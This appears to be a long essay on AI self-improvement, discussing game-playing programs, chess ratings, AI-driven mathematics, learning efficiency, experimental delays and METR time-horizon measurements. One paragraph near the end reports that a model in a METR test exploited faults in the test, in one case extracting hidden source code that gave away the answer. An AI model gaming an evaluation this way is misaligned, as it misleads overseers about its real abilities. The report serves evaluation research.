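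According to OpenAI (2019), the program played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, averaging 250 years a day on the 180 days it was training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that each game ran at about half normal speed because the computers could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. At that speed, playing 250 years a day takes about 180,000 simultaneous games. The program's advantage came from pooling what all the copies learned in one network, since no single copy gained experience faster than a human player would.

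In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4 percent of them, although people abandoned 3,140 of those games. An earlier version, with about 10,000 years of experience, had lost to professionals in August 2018. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to training the later version with eight times as much computation.

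When it won, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and people had written rules for some of its decisions, such as which items to buy. OpenAI tried training it with up to 25 characters. With the new ones, it reached about the 95th percentile of players but was not learning fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match. Twenty-nine teams from the public also found ways to beat it. Still, self-play had worked in a game with hidden information and long delays between decisions and their results.

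### From a simulator to a real robot

OpenAI used the same training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block to a chosen position. The program learned entirely in simulation and then controlled a physical hand. Moving from simulation to a real hand is harder than moving from one game of Dota to another, because no simulator reproduces friction, motors and rubber fingertips exactly, and a program that relies on a quirk of the simulator will fail on the real robot.

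Developers solved this by varying the simulator. OpenAI (2018) describes an early Dota program that beat other programs but did badly against people. It started beating people after the developers began randomly changing the characters' health, speed and starting level during training. OpenAI's robotics team used similar randomisation to train a program to control a robot hand. If the weight of the simulated block varies and the fingers are sometimes slippery, the program has to learn movements that work in all these cases. The real hand is then one more variation, so the developers don't need to know its exact properties in advance.

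Simulation extends Premise 4 to some physical skills, because a robot can practise without waiting for the physical world. But a block in a hand is a small system, and engineers understand its physics well enough to know what to vary in the simulator and roughly by how much.

### Chess after machines passed people

Chess has the longest record of what happens after machines overtake people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept improving since.

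| Date | Player | Rating | Rating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | 2,882 | FIDE, the world chess federation |
| 2019 | Best engine | 3,529 | Swedish Chess Computer Association |
| July 2020 | Best engine | 3,558 | Swedish Chess Computer Association |
| December 2025 | Torch v4 | 4,090 | CCRL, Fischer Random |
| February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4,103 | CCRL, Fischer Random |

The Swedish ratings come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* by Grace, who counted at least 14 years of progress beyond the human level by 2020. The recent ratings are for Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They come from *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) and *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), by CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines. The jump from 3,558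 to 4,090 comes mostly from the change of list, not from better play, because Elo ratings are meaningful only relative to other players in the same pool.

The highest official chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, according to sheets.works' *The Elo Lie*. By late 2023 he was at 2,839 and the chess engine Stockfish was at 3,545. Taken at face value, that gap of 706 rating points means Carlsen would score about 1.7 points in 100 games against Stockfish. If the gap grew to 1,000, he would score about 0.3. The lead can keep growing, but this makes little difference to a person who already loses almost every game.

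Within a single list, the gains are modest. The best engine on the Swedish list gained 29 points between 2019 and July 2020. On the Fischer Random list, Stockfish 18 was 22 points above Stockfish 17.1, with a margin of error of 10 to 12 points on each rating. CCRL adjusts thinking time to match one fixed processor, so this gain came from better software, not faster chips. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know*, written when strong players still played computers regularly, found that the leading engines were gaining about 30 points a year against people. Engines are still improving, but these figures show no sign that the improvement is accelerating.

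Draws make the gains harder to interpret. Elo counts a draw as half a win, and the best engines now draw most of their games with each other. In a test posted in January in *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), Stockfish won 8,937 games, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over its opponents. Without the draws, Stockfish won 6.6 games for every one it lost, which would correspond to a lead of about 327 points. AlphaZero also scored 64 percent in its match against Stockfish, with 28 wins and 72 draws, so its lead comes out at about 100 points even though it never lost.

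Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the rating scale, and that perfect play by both sides is believed to lead to a draw. Even an engine that never made a mistake would draw with any opponent that made no serious ones. Ratings could therefore level off because engines have few mistakes left to correct, which would be a real ceiling, or because the remaining mistakes rarely lose games. Testers can partly separate these explanations by starting games from unbalanced positions, where a small difference in skill is more likely to decide the result.

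The human level that AI is compared with also changes. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) found that the quality of top players' decisions had improved fairly steadily over four decades, with no clear jump after neural-network engines arrived. Chess ratings measure players relative to one another, so Carlsen's rating would not show an improvement that all his rivals shared.

Chess therefore supports Conclusion A, at least over the decades so far, but not Conclusion B. But it is a weak test of Conclusion B, because getting better at chess does not make a program better at writing chess programs, and people have supplied many of the new ideas.

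### What the successes had in common

All these programs had a simulator that needed little computing power, and all the games had exact rules. AlphaZero used the rules to look ahead as well as to play, so even a small error in them would have affected everything it learned. Scoring was also automatic, so nobody had to judge AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess, which would have taken one person about 84 years at one minute a game without a break.

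How often a program receives a score also affects how well it learns. OpenAI gave its Dota programs points for collecting resources and killing opponents as well as for winning. When it trained a simpler one-against-one version on wins and losses alone, the program learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level. A score at the end of a long task gives little information about which of thousands of decisions were good. Somebody who understood Dota had to choose what earned the extra points, and most jobs have no signs of progress that are so easy to count.

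Developers now build machine environments for language models that act as agents. A typical programming environment contains a copy of some software, a description of a bug and a set of tests. The agent edits the code, and the computer runs the tests to score the result. The environment is exact because it uses the real software rather than a model of it. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post on AI agents, describes a related loop outside training, in which agents inspect their failed runs, edit their own tools and instructions, test the changes and keep the ones that work.

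Test scores are an imperfect measure of code quality. Tests check only what their writer thought of checking, so code can pass them and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. Chess doesn't have this problem, because winning is the whole aim. *The Eon of Simulation*, an essay on self-improvement, argues more generally that progress on a benchmark is real, but only as far as the simulation allows.

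A neural network may be able to learn the rules of a world when nobody can write them down. Such a network, called a learned world model, is trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each possible action, and an agent can then practise inside its predictions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can explore, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Its Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a model built from recorded play, without playing the real game during training. These systems make simulators available for many more subjects, but an agent can learn to exploit errors in the predictions. A model is also likely to be least accurate about situations missing from its recordings, which are the ones an agent would have to explore to discover anything new.

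### Mathematics as a machine environment

Mathematics shares the useful features of chess, and its results matter outside the game. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof so precisely that a program can check every step. The check is exact, takes little computation, and requires no experiment. Left to Solve, a website that offers open problems to AI agents, uses a proof checker instead of a person to decide which solutions count.

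Mathematics advanced unusually fast in the second half of 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted how many of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

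Thirty-two problems were solved in six months, 16 times the rate of the best previous year. This is strong evidence for Premise 4 in a subject that people cared about long before computers existed. But it is not evidence of a steady 16-fold speedup, because mathematicians had built up the list over decades, and new systems may have solved the problems within their reach all at once. At the same rate, the remaining 68 would last only about 13 months.

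*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. About 63 percent of those results were full solutions, and another 27 percent solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems, including several of the highest importance, but most remained out of reach. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing time on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, by the paper's estimate.

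Only 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model's ability was not limited to work already in a form that a computer could check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Translating problems into Lean also takes work. Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 already have Lean statements.

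A proof checker also cannot measure whether a theorem is worth proving. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. A machine can produce proofs much faster than people can understand them, so its lead in proving theorems may grow faster than its effect on anything else.

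### Lee's objection

The journalist Timothy Lee, writing in Understanding AI, thinks that people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he objects that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. His fuller argument, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), is that chess differs from most important work. Chess has simple, fixed rules and no hidden information, so a program can always play better by calculating more. Most important work, Lee argues, depends on knowledge that calculation can't supply. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb, and a company finds out whether customers want a product by making it and trying to sell it. This kind of trial and error is slow and usually needs other people's help.

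Lee also expects AI to level off near the human level on many tasks, because it will reach the limits of what people know. He compares such an AI to a physics student who has learned everything in 20 textbooks and would gain little from another 180.

OpenAI Five's win at Dota, a game with hidden information, partly answers this objection. But its developers could train it in the game itself, so the win does not show how to simulate something that nobody has programmed. Lee raised the difficulty of trial and error with Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that don't depend on exact measurements, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This is plausible for some engineering problems, but it assumes that a robust design exists and that the machine can recognise it without testing.

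The robotic hand example is a better reply, because an inaccurate simulator was good enough. The developers needed a range of simulated hands wide enough to include something like the real one, so they did not have to measure everything about it. Developers can then use real-world data to find the range and check the result, which takes much less data than building an exact simulated copy.

The reply works only where people understand the mechanism but are unsure of the numbers. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a block is can try a hundred values, but a biologist who doesn't know which proteins a drug will affect can't vary a quantity that the simulator leaves out. Similarly, random variations of known customers won't include a taste that nobody has noticed. Lee is right about subjects of this kind, and his objection also applies to learned world models, because they need recordings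 of the real world.

His prediction of a plateau has failed in mathematics, where AI has gone beyond the limits of human knowledge. The student in his example could not discover new physics by reading more textbooks, but a mathematician can discover new theorems by thinking, and a computer can check them. Whether AI reaches a plateau in a field depends on whether it can verify its answers without waiting for real-world results.

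### Where machines can practise

| Subject | Can a computer run it? | Can a computer score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board games and video games | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| Proving a formally stated theorem | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| Repairing or speeding up code | Yes, exactly | Mostly, if the tests are good |
| Handling solid objects with a robot | Approximately | Yes, for simple goals |
| Finding out how a new drug affects patients | Only in small part | Only after slow trials |
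| Running a hospital, negotiating a treaty or choosing a product to sell | No | Not reliably, and often only after years |

Premise 4 is well supported for the first three rows, and for the fourth where engineers understand the physics. In the last two rows, machines can read, reason and suggest experiments faster than people, but they still have to wait for the results, as people do.

AI research does not fit neatly into any row. A training run takes place entirely inside computers, so the experiment is real rather than simulated, and a computer can score the new model on many kinds of test. But a full-sized run is far too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times. Machines can practise cheaply on small models, as Claude does when it speeds up training code. Developers must still do the large run to learn whether an improvement found on a small model also works on a large one.

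## How fast humans and machines learn

In its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played about a hundred times as many games of Go as a professional plays in a lifetime. It learned far faster than people do in terms of elapsed time, but far less from each game. Premise 4 is about elapsed time, so a machine that learns little from each attempt can still satisfy it by making enough attempts.

Several things determine how fast a learner improves:

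- Processing speed: how quickly one copy of the learner gets through a trial, such as a game or a page of text.
- Number of copies: how many of them practise at the same time.
- Sharing: how much of what one copy learns reaches the others.
- Sample efficiency: how much the learner gains from each example or trial.
- Continual learning: whether it goes on learning after its training ends, while it works.

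Machines can run as a huge number of copies and usually process information much faster than people, but people need far less data to learn something and are much better at continuing to learn from new experience.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks machines have two great advantages over people: a model survives the destruction of the computer it runs on, and copies of a model can share what they learn. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of identical copies that study different data and then average their weight changes.

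Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.50 in all three copies. After each copy studies its own data, copy A would raise the weight by 0.04, B would lower it by 0.01, and C would raise it by 0.03. The average is a rise of 0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52. They do the same for every other connection, so each copy gains some of what the others learned from data it never saw.

Geoffrey Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits when they share what they have learned (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). Speech carries about 40 bits a second, so a person would have to talk nonstop for about 800 years to pass on as much. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, on the page for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton puts digital models "millions of times" ahead of us at sharing information.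 People cannot average their brains' connections, because no two brains are wired the same way. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the pupils must adjust their own connections until they can produce similar ones.

Counting bits exaggerates the advantage, though. Most of the trillion bits are tiny adjustments, while a short sentence such as "that mushroom is poisonous" can save the listener's life. Hinton also says the chatbot knows thousands of times more than one person. But people share their knowledge too, in books and schools, and the chatbot got nearly all of its knowledge from what people had shared.

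Averaging also has diminishing returns. When copies average their changes once, the result is the same as if one copy had studied all their examples before changing anything. If 10,000 copies study similar examples, the random error in the average is 100 times smaller than in one copy's change, but the model has still taken only one step. More copies help most when they study different things. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested this on a small scale by training models on 100,000 words of what children heard. When the words came from more children, the models got better at predicting what other children would hear, but their grammar showed no clear trend. That makes sense, because families talk about different things but mostly use the same grammar.

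Simple averaging works only if the copies are nearly identical, because the same connection can do different jobs in models trained separately. Some transfer is still possible between related models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) describes grafting a few layers of weights into other models of the same design, without further training. The grafts improved mathematical performance on average. The receiving models could also still solve more of the problems they had solved before than they could after grafts in other places, so the choice of layers mattered.

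### What a child learns from a million words

Children learn language from far fewer words than many current language models do. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 100 million to 1 billion. Developers train many current language models on 1 to 10 trillion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would take about 1.4 million years to hear 10 trillion.

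Part of this difference arises because the models learn more than a child does. No 13-year-old can draft contracts in several languages and also write code, so some of those trillions of words teach facts and skills that the child doesn't have. The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest held every year since 2023, allows a fairer comparison. Contestants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers test the models on grammar and understanding.

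The best models in the 2023 contest outscored Meta's Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the contest, conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet by humanlike means. One difference from human learning is that the models could reread their text, which the 2023 rules did not count as extra text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks now allow ten passes through the text but still do not limit computation. Developers can therefore make up for scarce data by computing more with each word, which is useful because they can still buy more chips after they have used up the text on the internet.

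Most of the promising improvements have come from changing the design of the network or what it has to predict. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its developers changed which words they hid as training went on. Many contestants in 2023 gave their models easy text before hard text, but this mostly failed. The 2026 contest adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

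The gap is harder to close for meaning than for grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of videos of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on artificial text. A transcript leaves out what the child could see and touch, so a model that reads "put it in there" has much less to learn from than the child had.

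### Children speed up

Children, apparently unlike language models, also get better at learning words. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' records of which words 1,841 children could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 10 percent as a child got 10 percent older. In the five groups of children he studied, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the same increase in age multiplies the odds by 2.7.

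Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ was about 1, meaning that each additional word of speech brought the same proportional return. Children, by contrast, need fewer repetitions as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

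Conclusion B requires increasing returns of some kind, and here only the children have them. But children may speed up partly because their brains mature, and better control of the mouth and tongue would also raise the number of words that parents record. Neither change can continue for long after childhood. Frank also suggests that children learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. A machine might be able to do the same.

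In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), Frank says that toddlers can form sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million is "a nonsense generator". This is compatible with the good BabyLM results, because picking the grammatical sentence from a pair is easier than holding a conversation.

### Sixty thousand years of StarCraft

The gap is also large in games. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies and can see only part of the map. It first learned by imitating human games, then played the equivalent of about 60,000 years against versions of itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of play, so AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much. With a more realistic 20,000 hours of practice, the ratio is about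 26,000.

Human players have a head start because they already know what an army is and why it is bad to be surrounded. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, argues that any system must learn slowly if it starts from nothing, and that a system learns fast by reusing what it or its designer already knows. On this view, evolution did much of the human brain's learning in advance.

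This helps explain why machines learn slowly, but it doesn't make them any faster. It also suggests that ratios in the thousands apply mainly to machines that start with little knowledge. A trained large language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, much as an adult can. It needed trillions of words to get to that point, but developers need to do this training only once and can then copy the model.

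### Learning after training

A new nurse gets better at the job every week, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so it is no more skilled after a million conversations than after one. It can use what someone tells it during a conversation and save notes to reread later, but notes are a poor substitute for skill. Developers can train the next model on records of the current one's work, in which case the learning arrives in batches, with each new model.

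According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in September 2025 that realising the full power of experience would take continual learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn), "which we don't yet have". One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. If developers train a chess network on draughts, the training changes the weights the network uses for chess, and its chess gets worse. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples with the new ones, but they then have to keep the old examples and use more computation.

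Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The proposed cure builds on continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning. Sutton knows the problem as well as anyone, but his company depends on solving it.

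Continual learning could also weaken the advantage Hinton describes. If 10,000 copies of a model spend a year learning in 10,000 different offices, their weights drift apart, and simply averaging them may damage what each copy has learned. Developers could average the weights every night to keep the copies alike, but then no copy could specialise fully in its own office. They could also have the copies teach one another through text or examples, as people do, although machines would read much faster.

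### A machine that needs 1,000 times more practice

The effects of speed, copies, sharing and sample efficiency multiply together:

learning speed relative to a person = (trial speed × copies × share of trials that help) ÷ extra trials needed

Suppose a person doing one trial an hour needs 100 trials to learn a skill, and a machine needs 100,000.

| Learner | Useful trials per hour | Time to learn | Compared with the person |
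|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 100 hours | – |
| Machine in a simulator a million times faster than real time | 1,000,000 | 6 minutes | 1,000 times faster |
| One copy in the real world | 1 | 11 years | 1,000 times slower |
| 10,000 copies in the real world that pool results perfectly | 10,000 | 10 hours | 10 times faster |
| 10,000 copies, a tenth of whose trials add anything new | 1,000 | 100 hours | The same |
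| 10,000 copies worth only 100, because their trials overlap heavily | 100 | 1,000 hours | 10 times slower |

The same machine can learn a thousand times faster than a person or a thousand times slower, depending on whether it can practise in a simulator. In the real world, the comparison also depends on how well copies of the machine can pool what they learn. If the value of the copies grows only with the square root of their number, it would take a million copies to match one person.

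The order of the trials matters too. If the 10,000 copies pool their results perfectly, each does only ten trials. But if each round of trials builds on the results of the one before, and learning the skill takes at least 200 rounds, the machine needs at least 200 hours however many copies there are.

The expense and risk of practice also matter. Folding laundry 100,000 times for practice would be expensive but possible, while nobody would allow 100,000 practice operations on patients.

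On the other hand, a machine has to learn a skill only once, because developers can copy the result to other machines. Suppose a person needs 100 trials to learn a skill and a machine needs 100,000. If 1,000 people learn it, they need as many trials between them as the machine does. If a million people learn it, they need 100 million. A machine with terrible sample efficiency can therefore still need fewer trials in total for common jobs like driving. It compares worst with people when a skill is rare or keeps changing, as in most research, where nobody can collect 100,000 trials before the problem changes.

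### Delays that thinking cannot remove

Some experiments take a fixed time whoever runs them. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a billion from a single cell takes about 30 days. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, plus the time to recruit patients. Running a hundred such experiments at once gives more results, but the first result doesn't come any sooner.

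Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, builds a model around this point in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He treats research as a series of tests that each take a fixed time. Before each test, the researcher chooses a hypothesis, which is the best one available with probability β. Otherwise the choice is random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of all hypotheses that would bring progress.

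chance that a test brings progress = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose that one hypothesis in a hundred is good and that each test takes a month. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in about 11 percent of tests, so makes progress about every nine months. A superintelligent researcher with a β of 0.9 succeeds in about 90 percent of tests, so makes progress about every five weeks. Even a researcher who always chose a good hypothesis would have to wait a month for each result. The speedup can never exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is 9 here.

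The model already accounts for the common reply to Luuk, that better thinkers need fewer tests. Luuk argues that choosing tests well cannot shorten the ones that remain. In simulations, a perfect chooser took about 9 units of time to make every available discovery when each test took 1 unit, and about 900 when each test took 100.

The simulations also show that intelligence helps most on hard problems. When no hypotheses were sure to be useless, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When three-quarters were useless, it finished 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the ordinary agent slowed down, while the superintelligent agent's time rose only from 12 steps to 13.

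Compulsory approvals reduce a superintelligent agent's advantage in the same way slow tests do. In a digital setting with fast tests, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut that advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Waiting for approval adds relatively little to an ordinary researcher's total time, because most of it already goes on bad ideas, but it makes up most of the total for an agent that wastes no time.

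The fixed test time is a sound idea, but little evidence supports the ceiling of 9. It comes from assuming that an ordinary researcher makes the best choice a tenth of the time. If people do so only once in a thousand tries, the ceiling is 900, and nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth.

The model also leaves out better test design. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds kills a microbe and each test takes a month. Testing them one by one would take about 42 years on average. If the compounds still work when mixed, a chemist can test half of them together, keep whichever half contains the active one, and repeat. This takes ten tests, or ten months. With enough equipment, the chemist can test all 1,000 separately in one month. Cleverness and money can cut the time about 500-fold, far more than 9-fold, but not below the month that a single test takes.

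Some writers think a good enough mind could skip most experiments. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The essay argues that data contains only a limited amount of information. If you know that someone has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female, you can't work out the sex of the third, however intelligent you are.

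Even if the superintelligence thought of relativity, it would still have to test the theory. Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. More intelligent physicists might have designed a better detector sooner, but somebody would still have had to build it. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger where the data already exist and people have failed to see what follows from them. A machine that read all the medical literature might make many discoveries of that kind, and would need experiments only to confirm them.

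Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception and that purely digital work can move much faster. AI research is largely digital, although its experiments still have to wait for scarce chips. In physical science, if people need nine tests for each discovery, machines need one, and every test takes a month, then machines make nine discoveries for every human one. As in the earlier model of steady gains, the gap in total discoveries keeps growing, but the ratio stays at nine to one, and neither side speeds up unless the tests get shorter.

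Machines might shorten slow trials. For example, they might find a substance in the blood that predicts within weeks whether a drug will prevent heart attacks. But someone would first have to run at least one slow trial to show that the prediction was right.

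## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

AI research has few of the delays of a drug trial, so whether Premise 3 is true of it depends mainly on how good AI systems are at the work. Much of the work is programming, such as writing and debugging training code. Researchers also design experiments, interpret noisy results and decide what to try next. Programming is the easiest part to test, and the part where AI systems have improved most.

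### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of this progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

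METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, *t*. If *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

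chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *b* controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

METR (2026) clarifies that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, rather than how long a model can work alone, as is often assumed. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. A model also doesn't have even odds of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

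METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates, from an enlarged set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Year | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

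From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. From 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024 every 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers would not be able to keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about a tenfold increase per year.

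A constant doubling time is not enough to establish Conclusion B. The shorter doubling times since 2023 may be a sign of acceleration, but they also depend on METR's choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older set of tasks and 131 days with the newer set.

The time-horizon scale is another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide changes in how fast the models are improving. The trend also isn't evidence for Premise 5, because developers' spending on chips and data was rising throughout.

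### Running out of long tasks

METR's estimates have become less reliable as the models have improved. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate of the task length at which it would succeed half the time depends on a handful of results.

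Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, down from the 14.5 hours METR reported before correcting a statistical mistake. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, with a wide interval. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

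The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change how fast the horizons grow. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the doubling time.

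Even an exact horizon would apply only to work like METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's measurements could still be right, since the companies' work is messier and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But the gap is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of a researcher's actual job.

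### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to real AI research. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record builds on the previous record's code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

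In April 2026 METR classified every speedrun record by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting the training schedule, together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5. Techniques that contestants imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times.

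An AI system with no deep ideas could therefore have done most of this work, as long as others had already invented the techniques it imported. Inventions became more common once the contestants had caught up with published research, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones. The one early invention was Muon, a method of adjusting a network's weights that the developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted.

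Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always together with a person. One agent, Station, found that the program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. But it notes that four recent human records picked at random might look much the same, so this is weak evidence that agents lack depth.

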